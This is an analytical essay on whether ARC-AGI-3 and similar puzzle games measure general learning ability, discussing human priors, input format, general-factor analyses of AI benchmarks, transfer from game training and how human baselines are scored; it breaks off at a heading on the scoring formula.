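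One of their results seems to contradict Dubey and colleagues. In Frostbite, a game about building an igloo, they blurred the birds, fish, crabs and clams so that players could see only that something was there. The average first-round score was 417 with the blur and 356 without it, not a significant difference. Reading the manual raised the score to 1,848, and watching someone else play for a minute and a half raised it to 1,144.

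This may be because recognising a bird isn't very useful in Frostbite, where birds push the player around. Recognising a key beside a locked door is much more informative. The water, ice and igloo were also still easy to recognise despite the blur. Both experiments suggest that people's general assumptions about objects help them more than their knowledge of particular things.

If these assumptions make people fast, they should make a machine fast too. Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, tested this with a program called EMPA. It assumes that the world contains classes of objects, that objects affect each other only on contact, and that a game ends when the number of some kind of object reaches zero. As it plays, it looks for the rules that best explain what has happened so far. To explore,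 it plans routes that bring together kinds of object it has never seen touch.

Three hundred people played 90 small games, with every object drawn as a plain coloured block. Tsividis and colleagues scored efficiency from the number of levels a player won and the number of steps taken. EMPA's efficiency was within a factor of ten of people's on 79 of the 90 games. A standard deep reinforcement learning system was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games, and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. In one game, players push boxes into holes to reach a key. EMPA finished all five levels in under 1,000 steps, while the deep learning system needed 250,000 steps for the first two levels and never finished the rest.

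EMPA owes a lot of this to its designers. Its language for describing rules is a subset of the one in which the games themselves are written. With ten kinds of object, that language can describe more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ games, but about 125 yes-or-no answers are enough to pick one out. The designers supplied the rest of what EMPA needed to know before play began. EMPA also receives a list of the objects and their positions, so it never has to find them in an image. *Building AIs that learn and think like people* argues that the whole algorithm is tuned to its own set of games and that the phrase "human-level" hides how immature the approach is.

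Tsividis and colleagues acknowledge that EMPA might do worse in games that fit its assumptions less closely. Their experiment shows that suitable assumptions can make a learner thousands of times faster, but not that EMPA has a greater ability to learn than the system it beat. Chollet's formula would heavily penalize EMPA's built-in knowledge.

### Is it fair to test machines on human priors?

These experiments support the obvious objection that games like ARC-AGI-3 reward players for making the same assumptions as people. A system with different assumptions could fail without being any worse at learning. The people who took 20 minutes over the fully disguised game were still as able to learn as before, but the disguise had removed the clues that their assumptions depended on.

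It is also easy to design a game in which human assumptions lower the player's score. Dubey and colleagues made one with a robot, a princess and rewards hidden in what looked like empty space. All 30 human players assumed that the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward. A benchmark made only of such games would rank that program above people.

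ARC Prize replies that every test requires some prior knowledge, and that its own tests require only a few kinds, which it declares and which practically everyone has. Chollet wrote in 2019 that he had designed the priors in his first puzzles to be "as close as possible to innate human priors", so that people and machines could be compared fairly. A law exam requires years of study that most people have not done, and a high score may reflect how many past papers the candidate has seen. A game about objects that move and collide requires much less prior knowledge, and developers know in advance what that knowledge is.

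That is a good reason to prefer these games to tests of knowledge, but it is less convincing as support for the claim that they measure learning ability alone. Declaring a prior does not give it to a system that lacks it, and EMPA's designers had to work hard to put a few simple ideas about objects into a usable form. ARC Prize's official leaderboard also excludes systems that developers have specially prepared for ARC-AGI-3, including by building in such priors.

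If a test is meant to show whether a machine can learn what people learn as quickly as they do, then human priors belong in it, and a machine without them does fall short. But that machine may lack suitable assumptions rather than learning ability. The two problems would need different fixes, and the score does not distinguish between them.

A language model has prior knowledge in the ordinary sense, since it has read far more about objects, gravity and video games than any person. This knowledge can mislead it. The models Kamradt described mistook a new game for Pac-Man, which is much the same mistake people made with the princess. A model may also be unable to apply what it knows, because it receives the board in a form that makes objects hard to recognise.

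### A picture or 4,096 numbers

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* states that "Humans and AI received identical information". This is true of the instructions, but people saw coloured shapes on a screen, whereas ARC Prize's standard harness gives a model each frame as text, a 64-by-64 grid of numbers that stand for colours. The grid contains all the information in the picture, since one could recover the picture by colouring in the squares. However, *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that even a small ARC puzzle becomes far harder for people when it is written as rows of digits.

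Wang and colleagues used three sets of visual puzzles similar to ARC to test how often AI models fail at such puzzles because they misread the picture. In the ordinary test, a model looked at all the images and answered. In the two-stage test, a model first described each image in words without seeing the others, so the descriptions could not hint at the rule. It then solved the puzzle using both the descriptions and the images. GPT-4o's success rate on Mini-ARC, a set of simplified ARC puzzles, rose from 8% to 20%. On a set about cause and effect, a much weaker model called LLaVA-1.5 rose from 22% to 34.5% with its own descriptions and to 82.5% with GPT-4o's. GPT-4o alone scored 93%.

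They also read the models' explanations of their wrong answers and attributed about 80% of the failures to perception. This probably overstates the problem, because they assigned each failure to the first step that went wrong, and perception comes first. A model that misread the picture and would also have missed the rule was counted only as misreading the picture. In their sample of 50 Mini-ARC puzzles, the descriptions reduced perception errors from 39 to 24, but reasoning errors rose from 5 to 13, so correct answers increased by only 7. This suggests that fixing a perception error exposed a reasoning error about half the time.

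The models in that study were already old, and they were given images, which models of that period handled poorly. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) tested several models on 480 simple ARC-style puzzles, presented both as text, in grids of numbers, and as images. OpenAI's o3 solved 77.1% of them as text and 5.6% as images. People, who saw images, solved 73%. On this evidence, receiving the puzzles as grids of numbers helped o3 a great deal.

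But writing the colours as numbers also changed the puzzle. In one task, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, working from text, proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by colour number, and removing the first two. This rule fitted all the examples but gave the wrong answer on the test. The numbers were arbitrary, and a person looking at coloured squares could not have used their order. Beger and colleagues found that the models' rules for text puzzles often relied on such unintended patterns. When the models worked from images, they often stated the intended rule but failed to draw the right grid. Accuracy therefore overstated the models' ability at abstraction with text and understated it with images.

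*Think Visually, Reason Textually* (2025) also separates finding a rule from applying it. It reports that images improved models' ability to find the rule by 3.2% on average. This effect is small compared with the others.

All of these were static puzzles. In an interactive game, misreading the board does more harm, because it wastes moves and the score depends on the number of moves. Banwait tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored below 1% when ARC-AGI-3 came out, on the first level of the game ls20. Given the level as a grid of numbers, the model made 200 to 300 moves, kept running into walls and never finished. Given a picture, it finished in 12 to 24 moves. People need about 10. Banwait concludes that perception, rather than planning, limits models on these games.

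This was one trial on one introductory level, and Banwait's other evidence is weaker than it looks. On a harder level of the same game, the model failed with screenshots alone and finished in 6 moves when Banwait added a written briefing. But Banwait used the briefing to explain what the objects did and how the game worked, which the player is supposed to discover. Banwait later built a complete game-playing system that computes its own briefing from the grid, without being told the rules. Turning the briefing on raised the system's efficiency score on the public games from 59.4% to 63.5%, a fairly modest gain if perception is the main obstacle.

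*VISTA* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2026) offers a better test, covering all 25 public games. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, had a published score of 13.33 with the standard harness. When Han and colleagues replaced the grids of numbers with images and changed nothing else in the harness, the model scored 47.32. They then built a much richer harness, which let the model look back at any earlier frame, and the score rose to 99.00. Switching back to numbers in that harness barely changed the score, although the model took slightly more moves and processed more than twice as much data.

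So the format mattered a great deal in one setting and hardly at all in the other. This is probably because a model with good records can work out a board's layout once and refer back to it, while a model with poor records has to work it out repeatedly. Appearance still had some effect in the richer harness, where the score fell from 99.00 to 84.12 when Han and colleagues redrew the games in three dimensions without changing the rules or goals. They also note that the public games came out before the models did, so the models' training data may have included them.

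ARC Prize argues that neither perception nor the text format holds models back. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that one model scored 0% on a version of a game by itself and 97.1% with a harness built by outside researchers, even though the game's format stayed the same. This shows that the format does not make the games impossible, and the VISTA result with numbers supports the same conclusion. However, a good harness may succeed partly by making up for a bad format, so the format could still hurt a model that plays without one.

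ARC Prize gave people pictures of the games, and switching to pictures raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score by 34 points. Its original score of 13.33 therefore reflected both how well it learned the games and how well it could read the board, so it would be a mistake to treat the whole gap between that score and a person's as a difference in ability to learn. One could argue that a generally intelligent system should cope with any format, and that working out where the objects are is part of the challenge, but that would be reasonable only if people had faced the same challenge.

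## Whether an arbitrary task can measure a general ability

The third assumption in the inference is that winning a game nobody needs to win draws on the same ability as learning a job or a language. The inference depends on this even if the game is equally new to a person and a machine, and both can read the board. Psychologists have relied on a similar assumption for about a century. Intelligence tests are full of tasks that nobody does outside a testing room, yet the scores help to predict how people do at school and at work.

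### The general factor in people

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman reported that schoolchildren who did well in classics also tended to do well in French, mathematics and telling musical notes apart. Psychologists have since found that in nearly every varied set of mental tests, people who score above average on one test tend to do so on the others, though the correlations are often modest. Spearman attributed the pattern to a general factor, or g, a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the correlation between the tests.

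In its simplest form, the theory splits each score into two parts:

Score = λ × g + whatever is specific to that test

Here λ is the test's loading, its correlation with g. If the specific parts of two tests are uncorrelated, the correlation between the tests is the product of their loadings. Suppose a pattern puzzle has a loading of 0.8 and the exam at the end of a job training course has a loading of 0.6. Their scores will correlate at 0.8 × 0.6, or 0.48, even though the puzzle has nothing to do with the job. Any other task with a loading of 0.8 would predict the exam just as well. A puzzle with a loading of 0.2 would be nearly useless for predicting the exam, because their scores would correlate at only 0.12.

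Spearman thought that even ridiculous stunts would measure g, provided they correlated with it as highly as serious tests do. He called this the "indifference of the indicator". On this view, a task's pointlessness is no reason to reject it or to prefer it. This is the best defence of arbitrary tasks, but it depends on the correlation, which somebody has to measure.

The standard example is Raven's Progressive Matrices, which Spearman's student John Raven developed in the 1930s. Each problem is a grid of shapes that change from cell to cell according to some rule. One cell is missing, and the test-taker picks the piece that completes the grid. Although no job consists of solving these puzzles, people who are good at them also tend to have larger vocabularies, do better at arithmetic and get better marks at school. *ARCANA* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of analogies, calls the matrices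 a canonical and widely used test of fluid intelligence. Chollet's original ARC puzzles are similar, in that the test-taker also has to find a rule in coloured or patterned grids, without any words.

The success of such tests does not prove that they measure one general ability. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson, another British psychologist, pointed out that the same correlations would appear if the mind had many small, independent abilities and each test drew on a different handful of them. Any two tests would share some abilities by chance, and this overlap would produce a general factor in the statistics even if the mind had no general ability. Which explanation is right hardly matters for predicting exam results, but it matters more for claiming that a machine has general ability.

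### What practice does to the score

Someone who practises pattern puzzles gets better at them. If practice also raised g, the gains should be largest on the tests that depend most on g, which are those with the highest g loadings. In *Score Gains on g-Loaded Tests*, te Nijenhuis, van Vianen and van der Flier (2007) pooled 64 studies in which a total of 26,990 people took the same tests more than once. The correlation between a test's g loading and its score gain was −1.00, so scores rose least on the tests that best measured g.

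A perfect correlation should not be taken literally, because it was calculated after corrections for measurement error and similar problems, which make correlations stronger. The method is also only an indirect way to tell what happened to g. But the gains clearly did not follow the pattern that a rise in g would have produced.

Longer training doesn't seem to help much either. In *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, Sala and Gobet (2017) combined the results of experiments that taught children chess or music, or trained their working memory (the ability to hold and use information for a few seconds). The training appeared to improve other mental skills and schoolwork by a small to moderate amount. But better experiments found smaller benefits, especially when the comparison group also did an engaging activity. Sala and Gobet conclude that learning rarely transfers to distant skills. Strong chess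 players are more intelligent than average, but this is probably because intelligent people are more likely to become strong players.

A puzzle score means different things depending on how the test-taker got it. Two people with the same Raven's score may differ considerably in g if one of them has spent a month practicing matrices. The problem is much worse when interpreting a machine's score on a puzzle game, because developers can give a model more practice in a week than a person gets in a lifetime.

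### A general factor in AI models

Spearman's principle can only help with AI if AI systems have a general factor too. They do seem to have one, at least statistically.

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) collected the scores of 77 language models from 21 families on standard benchmarks covering general knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming, truthfulness and several languages. All were base models, which are trained to predict text but not further trained to follow instructions. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models. A single component captured nearly 80% of the variation and was roughly a weighted average of all the scores. Two more, which emphasised reasoning and programming, brought the total to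 about 97%.

Ruan and colleagues also used the components to predict how well GPT-4 would do at agent tasks, which require a model to act over many steps. They based the prediction on the relationship between simple benchmarks and agent tasks in models weaker than GPT-3.5, and it was accurate. This is fairly close to the indifference of the indicator, since answering short questions looks nothing like acting as an agent. It is not a pure case, because programming skill mattered most for the agent tasks.

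Others have found much the same with different models. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of Interrelated Cognitive-like Capabilities in Large Language Models*, attributed 66% of the variance in scores to one factor, compared with the 40 to 50% typical in people. They declined to call their factor artificial general intelligence, partly because the tests covered a narrower range than a good human intelligence test, which would include spatial problems. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor accounts for 75% of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks, and treats this partly as a warning that many benchmarks measure the same thing.

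*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, a 2025 analysis by the research organisation Epoch AI, covers a more varied collection of benchmarks and finds that the largest component captures a smaller share of the variance, about half. Every benchmark contributes to this component in the same direction. BALROG, a set of video games, has a weight of 0.27, compared with 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, and 0.23 for SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks. This suggests that scores on games can track general capability about as well as scores on useful work.

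Another, smaller component, only borderline significant, was high for models that were good at acting as agents but poor at vision and advanced mathematics. Most of these models were versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the name "Claudiness". Scores on the Factorio Learning Environment, in which a model builds factories in a video game, contribute noticeably to this component, so they partly reflect what one company chose to work on.

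A later analysis, Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated*, compared how 15 benchmarks rank the same models. The median rank correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. A model's rank on a mathematics test predicts its rank in programming nearly as well as it predicts its rank on another mathematics test. Correlations like these are the rationale for the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number.

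Researchers find one, two or three factors depending on their sample. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes the conflicting results mainly to changes in which models are available and to benchmark sets too narrow to represent the full range of mental tasks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which sets out the method behind the index, assumes a single capability number for each model but acknowledges that one number cannot fully describe what a model can do.

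### Size and age as explanations

Among children between four and twelve, shoe size correlates strongly with vocabulary because both increase with age. Release date plays a similar role for AI models. Newer models have usually had more computing power and better data, and they beat older ones at almost everything.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* warns that the correlation between two benchmarks depends partly on the range of models tested. One benchmark in its data covers models from 2019 to 2025, and models that far apart will rank in the same order on practically any test. Another covers only models released since December 2024, so its ranking has more room to differ from those of other benchmarks. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) paired each of 132 benchmarks with the other benchmark that best predicted its scores, and found a median correlation of 0.97. It attributes the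 high correlations between unrelated subjects to the choice of models rather than to a meaningful connection. Picking the best match from more than a hundred candidates would also have raised the median.

Mixing models of different sizes can even reverse a correlation. Across 4,576 models, scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, and MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles told as stories, correlate at about +0.5. Within a selected group of 188 models, the correlation is −0.64, so models that do better on one tend to do worse on the other. The full set hides this pattern because size raises both scores.

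This is not enough reason to dismiss the general factor. Ruan and colleagues found that, within most model families, the general component rose steadily with the logarithm of training compute, which explained more than 90% of the differences between models in the same family. Most of these models had simply learned to predict more text. If more of the same training improves common sense, arithmetic and programming together, it is improving something fairly general, whereas feet and vocabulary grow for separate reasons.

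Epoch AI calls the two possibilities a "deep" world and a "contingent" world. In the deep world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so developers who improve it raise performance on all of them. In the contingent world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together only because customers want all of these abilities and companies work on each one. Benchmark scores look about the same either way. The Claudiness component is slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's focus on programming agents did not also make its models exceptional at math.

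An arbitrary game is informative mainly if a general ability underlies performance on many different tasks. If every ability has to be developed separately, a score on the game reflects how much work someone has done on similar games. Epoch AI suggests testing which is true by checking whether scores on an unusual benchmark that no model has trained on correlate with general capability.

### How closely ARC-AGI tracks other benchmarks

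ARC-AGI-3 looked like such a benchmark when it came out, but in March 2026 every leading model scored below 1%, and scores must differ to show a correlation. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) illustrates the problem with two ordinary benchmarks. Scores on SWE-bench Verified and GPQA Diamond correlate at 0.72 across 34 models from ten companies, but the correlation is undetectable among the five models from before 2025, whose SWE-bench Verified scores fall in a narrow range. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored nearly full marks on ARC-AGI-3 with one of its harnesses. The benchmark could therefore have separated models only for a short time, and scores that depend so much on the harness are hard to compare across companies.

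The evidence on the older ARC puzzles is indirect. Epoch AI reports that individual benchmarks have correlations with the Epoch Capabilities Index ranging from 0.46 to 0.96, but it does not report the ARC correlation separately in its summary. Based on that range, the puzzles could be either a good or a mediocre indicator of general capability.

*A Fast and Loose Clustering of LLM Benchmarks* grouped 27 benchmarks by how similarly models performed on them, relative to other models. ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 landed in a group with difficult recent tests such as FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions in many subjects. The author calls this group "leftovers", whose members may have little in common beyond being too hard for older models, so the grouping may not show that the ARC puzzles track advanced reasoning. More strikingly,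 chess puzzles landed in the same group as programming and other economically useful tasks. Spearman would have predicted this, but the evidence is weak because many pairs of benchmarks had only a few models in common.

Vahdati and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion about ARC. They infer that broad knowledge and fluid reasoning are "orthogonal challenges" because language models scored above 90% in many subjects on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but below 20% on ARC-AGI-2. This gap shows only that ARC-AGI-2 was harder for the models of the time. Whether two tests measure the same thing depends on whether they put test-takers in the same order, and they can do so even if one is much harder, as a spelling test and a poetry exam might.

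Including people in the analysis changes the result. In *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab analyzed models and nine levels of human expertise in one statistical model. Most people score nearly perfectly on ARC-AGI and about as well as guessing on GPQA, while many models do the reverse, so no single scale can rank everyone correctly on both. When the Policy Lab used four scales, ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2 and VPCT (a test of where a falling ball will land) formed their own scale, which it named fluid intelligence.

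That name is an interpretation. The analysis had scores for only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark, and repeated runs produced different scales without added assumptions, such as that experts are at least as good as average people at everything. But the contrast between ARC-AGI and GPQA is plain in the raw scores. If ARC-AGI measured the same general dimension in people and machines, a model that could answer PhD-level questions should have solved the puzzles easily.

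### Tests that work only on people

Intelligence tests for people often include repeating a list of digits backwards. This is a reasonable indicator of general intelligence (g), because people who do it well tend to do other things well. But any computer can reverse a list of a million digits, and nobody takes this as a sign of intelligence. The test works on people because their memories are limited in similar ways and they all have to do the task in roughly the same way.

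A test can mislead even when it is used to compare groups of people. In the 1980s the political scientist James Flynn reported that young Dutch men's scores on a version of Raven's matrices had risen by about 20 IQ points in 30 years. Hardly anyone believes that their fathers were that much less intelligent. The matrices rank people of the same generation reasonably well, but the rise between generations apparently had another cause, perhaps greater familiarity with abstract puzzles. Comparing machines with people may be even less reliable, because they differ far more than two generations do.

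*PotARCin* (2026) tests whether a model that solves an ARC puzzle has the understanding we would expect of a person who solved it. For each puzzle, the model has to define the rule, classify and generate examples of it, edit them and apply the rule in reverse. With little time to reason, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 answered 84% of the original puzzles correctly but passed all five further tests on only 47% of them. Claude 4.6 Opus scored 88% and 38%.

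The gap is less damning than it looks, because anyone who passes each of five tests about 80% of the time will often fail at least one. If GPT-5.4's errors on the five had been unrelated, it would have passed all of them 34% of the time. It actually did so 47% of the time, which suggests that it grasped some rules as a whole. Showing that a correct answer means less for a machine than for a person would require people's results on the same five tests. Other evidence does point that way. Vahdati and colleagues cite a finding that the tasks that are difficult for people are not the ones that are difficult for AI systems, and some small networks that can do nothing except ARC puzzles solve a fair number of them.

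An arbitrary task can measure a general ability, but a task that measures it in people doesn't necessarily measure it in machines. ARC Prize can point out that nearly everyone can play its games and that people are generally intelligent, but this doesn't show that machines that play better are more intelligent.

### Does training on games improve anything else?

Correlations between benchmark scores across finished models can't show whether the models do well because of a general ability or because developers worked on many skills in parallel. Experiments can do better, because researchers can train a model on only one game and then test whether it gets better at other tasks.

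Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Play to Generalize*, used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model that can read images, on two games. In one, the model steered a snake towards apples on a ten-by-ten board while avoiding a rival snake. In the other, it judged how far an object had turned between two pictures. The training involved no school mathematics. Afterwards, the model's average score on three sets of mathematics problems with pictures rose from 47.7% to 50.6%. Its score also rose from 44.8% to 57.1% on geometry problems, and from 54.9% to 81.7% on CLEVR+, a set of arithmetic questions about scenes of solid shapes.

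The details weaken this as evidence for transfer from play. The instructions for the snake game included hints from another AI model on how to think, such as measuring the distance to the nearest apple along the grid. Without the hints, training on the game raised the mathematics score by only 0.3 points. The score on CLEVR+ still rose by more than 25 points, but a version of the same model that other researchers had trained on mathematics scored almost as high there (79.3%). The original model could probably already do much of this and needed only to get into the habit of reasoning before answering.

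Some of the transfer seems real. When Xie and colleagues rewarded random moves instead of good ones, the average barely changed, so just playing the game was not enough. Having the model imitate correct moves, rather than find them through rewards, lowered its mathematics score by 9.7 points. How a system acquires a game skill therefore matters a good deal.

The same experiment shows a practice effect in a machine. After training, the small model won eight of its ten snake matches against GPT-4o, a much larger OpenAI model. But GPT-4o scored higher on a set of college-level questions in six disciplines, 69.1% to 58.0%, so using the snake game as a test of general ability would have ranked the two models in the wrong order.

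In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained models on three text games: noughts and crosses, a negotiation over resources, and Kuhn poker, a tiny version of poker. Each model played against itself, so its opponent improved as it did. The researchers then averaged its scores on eight benchmarks, six in mathematics and two covering science and general knowledge.

| Model | Kind of model | Before | After |
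|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Base model | 34.0 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Base model | 39.5 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | Base model | 25.8 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Already trained to follow instructions | 23.9 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | Already trained to reason | 60.4 | 61.8 |

The three base models gained 8 to 10.5 points, and the two with further training gained 2 or less. Llama, one of those two, started with the lowest score of all, so a lack of room for improvement can't explain the difference. More likely, the games taught the base models general habits that ordinary training would also have taught them. Training on Kuhn poker alone raised the smallest Qwen model's score to 43.4, almost as high as training on all three games did. A game that simple can't teach much mathematics, so the model must already have had the knowledge.

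Liu and colleagues think the habits include working through cases one at a time and calculating expected values. They used GPT-4.1 to look for both in the models' written reasoning. Late in training, case-by-case analysis appeared in 72% of games and 71% of mathematics solutions, while expected values appeared in 78% of games but only 28% of solutions. This is consistent with their explanation but doesn't prove it, because mathematics problems often require working through cases anyway. Their comparison of opponents is stronger evidence. Training against an opponent that moved at random did not help, and training against a fixed opponent helped less than self-play because the model learned to exploit that opponent's weaknesses.

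Transfer between the games themselves was inconsistent. A model trained only on noughts and crosses won 24.4% of its Kuhn poker games against one of Google's Gemini models, hardly better than the untrained model's 21.5% and worse than random play, which won 31.3%. But an instruction-tuned model without this game training won 57.6% of its matches across six games, close to the 59.5% won by the model trained on all three training games. Broad training seems to have been about as useful for these games as playing them, as one would expect if the games drew on a general ability.

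Later experiments have not settled the matter. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), a small Qwen model improved at mathematics whether it trained on mathematics, science, logic or puzzles, though puzzles helped least. But it hardly improved at logic and puzzles unless it trained on logic or puzzles. If that holds more widely, a rise in mathematics scores after game training is weak evidence that games have any special effect, because almost any training produces such a rise. A low puzzle score would also mostly reflect a lack of practice at puzzles.

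*When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) is more favourable to games. It reports that further training on puzzles alone helped a 7-billion-parameter model solve more hard mathematics problems when it had many attempts at each. Ordinary reinforcement learning made the model carry its calculations further but also made it less likely to abandon an approach that wasn't working. Adding a bonus for novel reasoning partly preserved its tendency to change approach and improved the transfer. These results come from one model and one training method. *Stratagem* (2026) similarly attributes poor transfer partly to rules of thumb that work only in the game where a model learned them. How far any of this training carries over to other subjects "remains actively debated", according to *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026).

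The experiments give the third assumption some support. Games and mathematics share something that training on games can strengthen, so the contingent world can't be the full explanation. But the shared part looks small in models that have already had normal training, which are the models whose scores people argue about. A developer who trains a model on games can raise its game score far more than its performance on anything else.

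### Any goal at once

Another defence of arbitrary tasks, which does not depend on correlations, compares how much practice people and machines need to learn the same task. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) made this comparison with Frostbite, an Atari game in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes. It compared people with DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning system that had matched or beaten human players on 29 of 49 Atari games. After 924 hours of Frostbite, DQN scored less than a tenth as much as a professional player who had practised for about two hours. Improved versions reached 96% of the professional's score but needed hundreds of hours of play.

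The more interesting part of the argument begins once the game has been learned. Lake and colleagues ask the reader to imagine playing Frostbite with a new goal:

- Get the lowest possible score.
- Get as close as possible to 300 points without going over.
- Beat the friend playing next to you, but only just, so as not to embarrass them.
- Touch every ice floe on the screen exactly once.
- Finish each level at the last moment before freezing to death.
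- Teach a friend to play as efficiently as possible.

A person who knows the game can attempt any of these immediately. They know that floes drift, that water kills and that some jumps earn points, and they can use these facts to avoid points as well as collect them. DQN's training instead produced a fixed link between what is on the screen and which button to press, tuned to one score. To learn to lose as quickly as possible, it would have had to train all over again. Frostbite gives points for each floe along the way, so DQN depended on the game's designers for its intermediate goals too.

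On this view, the arbitrariness of a goal is part of the test. A goal that nobody would have prepared for can distinguish a player who understands the game from one who has only learned what to do in it, whereas both will score well on a sensible, familiar goal. Lake and colleagues accept that prior knowledge gives people an advantage, but reply that using it on new problems is what they want machines to do.

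The argument was very strong against DQN but is weaker against language models, because you can give a language model a new goal in a sentence. It also supports a somewhat different test from ARC-AGI-3. Each ARC-AGI-3 game has one hidden goal that stays the same, so a player has to discover an arbitrary goal but never has to switch goals. A system could do well by finding out what wins and repeating it, without learning much about the rest of the game.

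These benchmarks could easily add a test of whether a player can use what it learned to pursue a new goal. After the player finished a game, the tester could ask it to finish the last level again in exactly 40 moves, or to lose on purpose while touching every wall, and count the extra moves it needed to work out how. A person who understood the game would need few or none.

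## How ARC-AGI-3 turns play into a score

Even if learning an arbitrary game draws on a general ability, a percentage score on ARC-AGI-3 is good evidence of that ability only if the scoring rule rewards fast learning and the human score used for comparison means what it seems to mean. ARC Prize has published the rule, its reasons for the rule, and detailed human results for 25 of the games, so readers can check both conditions.

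### Building the games

Nothing on a game's grid changes until the player acts, because ARC Prize wanted to test reasoning rather than reflexes. In the game vc33, the player shifts volume between objects until their heights match certain marks. In ls20, the player carries a symbol across a map and has to transform it on the way to match another object. Every game has at least six levels and several mechanics. *Schema* (2026), which tests a program-writing agent on the 25 public games, counts 183 levels in total, with six to ten per game.

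The designers worked hard to stop random play from succeeding, partly because of a trial run in 2025. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) describes the trial, a contest with three public games and three hidden ones. The winner, StochasticGoose, was a simple neural network that learned which moves change the picture and concentrated on those. It finished 18 levels in 255,964 moves, or about 14,000 per level. ARC Prize concluded that brute force could beat a few of the preview games without any reasoning.

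ARC Prize tested the full benchmark with programs that pressed keys at random. These programs were not supposed to beat any level in runs of up to 50,000 moves, or any level after the first in runs of a million. ARC Prize also mapped the positions a player can reach in a level and the moves that connect them, to estimate how often random play would win. The limit was 1 in 10,000. First levels seem to have been exempt, since *ARC-AGI-3* gives the chance of beating the first level of ls20 at random as 1 in 355. This does little harm, because a first level makes up less than 5% of a game's score.

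These checks rule out blind luck but not a smarter search like StochasticGoose's. The move count is the main protection against such a search. The check that no short program can solve two of the games is also limited, because it compares the games only with each other. ARC Prize describes no comparable test of whether the games differ from existing video games.

The benchmark has 135 games. Anyone can play the 25 in the public set. ARC Prize uses the 55 in the semi-private set to score commercial models, which carries a small risk of leaks because the models run on their developers' servers. It uses the other 55, which are fully private, for the prize competition. ARC-AGI-2 had roughly ten public tasks for every private one. ARC Prize withheld most of the games this time because it suspects that companies' models had trained on large numbers of similar puzzles. It also made the withheld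 games harder than the public ones and gave them mostly different mechanics.

### What "humans can solve 100%" means

ARC Prize invited members of the public to a testing centre in San Francisco. They saw each game once and had one attempt at it. A session lasted 90 minutes and covered about nine games. Participants got a prompt to wrap up after 20 minutes on a game and had to stop after 30.

The technical paper reports 486 participants, 414 candidate games and 2,893 attempts. ARC Prize's later write-up of the human data gives 458 participants and doesn't explain the difference. The paper's totals work out to about seven attempts per candidate game, but it also says that exactly ten people tested each game. Sessions of 30 moves or fewer did not count as attempts, which may account for some of the gap.

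A game could enter the benchmark only if at least two people finished all of its levels. ARC Prize sent games that failed this test back to their developers. So "humans can solve 100%" means that at least two people finished each game. It does not mean that a typical person would finish all of them, or even most of them. The results for the public games vary a lot:

| Game | Levels | Attempts | Finished every level |
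|---|---|---|---|
| r11l | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| cd82 | 6 | 11 | 8 |
| tu93 | 9 | 13 | 9 |
| tr87 | 6 | 12 | 6 |
| lp85 | 8 | 54 | 15 |
| g50t | 7 | 14 | 3 |
| sp80 | 6 | 12 | 2 |
| bp35 | 9 | 14 | 2 |
| All 25 public games | 183 | 342 | 145 |

Overall, players finished the game in 42% of attempts. In 15 of the 25 games, fewer than half of the players finished. The completion rate is probably lower for the withheld games, since ARC Prize made those harder on purpose.

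Requiring only two successes lets through some games that most people cannot finish. If each player has a 20% chance of finishing a game, there is a 62% chance that at least two out of ten will.

But people could probably do better than 42% if they had more reason to persist. ARC Prize paid them $115 to $140 for the session and only $5 for each game they solved. Because the session had a fixed length, a player who was stuck could earn more by giving up and trying an easier game. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed*, a LessWrong post, makes the same complaint about the human tests for ARC-AGI-2 and argues that the leaderboard should have listed humans at about 53% instead of 100%. On ARC-AGI-3, the median failed attempt lasted only 5.9 minutes, so many players seem to have quit long before time ran out. ARC Prize had already excluded sessions in which people rushed through the games with little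 effort.

ARC Prize's headline comparison at launch, 100% for humans and 0.26% for AI, used two different measures. The human figure is the share of games that at least two people finished, and the AI figure is an efficiency score for each model. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* pointed out at the time that people and machines were not on the same scale.

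### The formula

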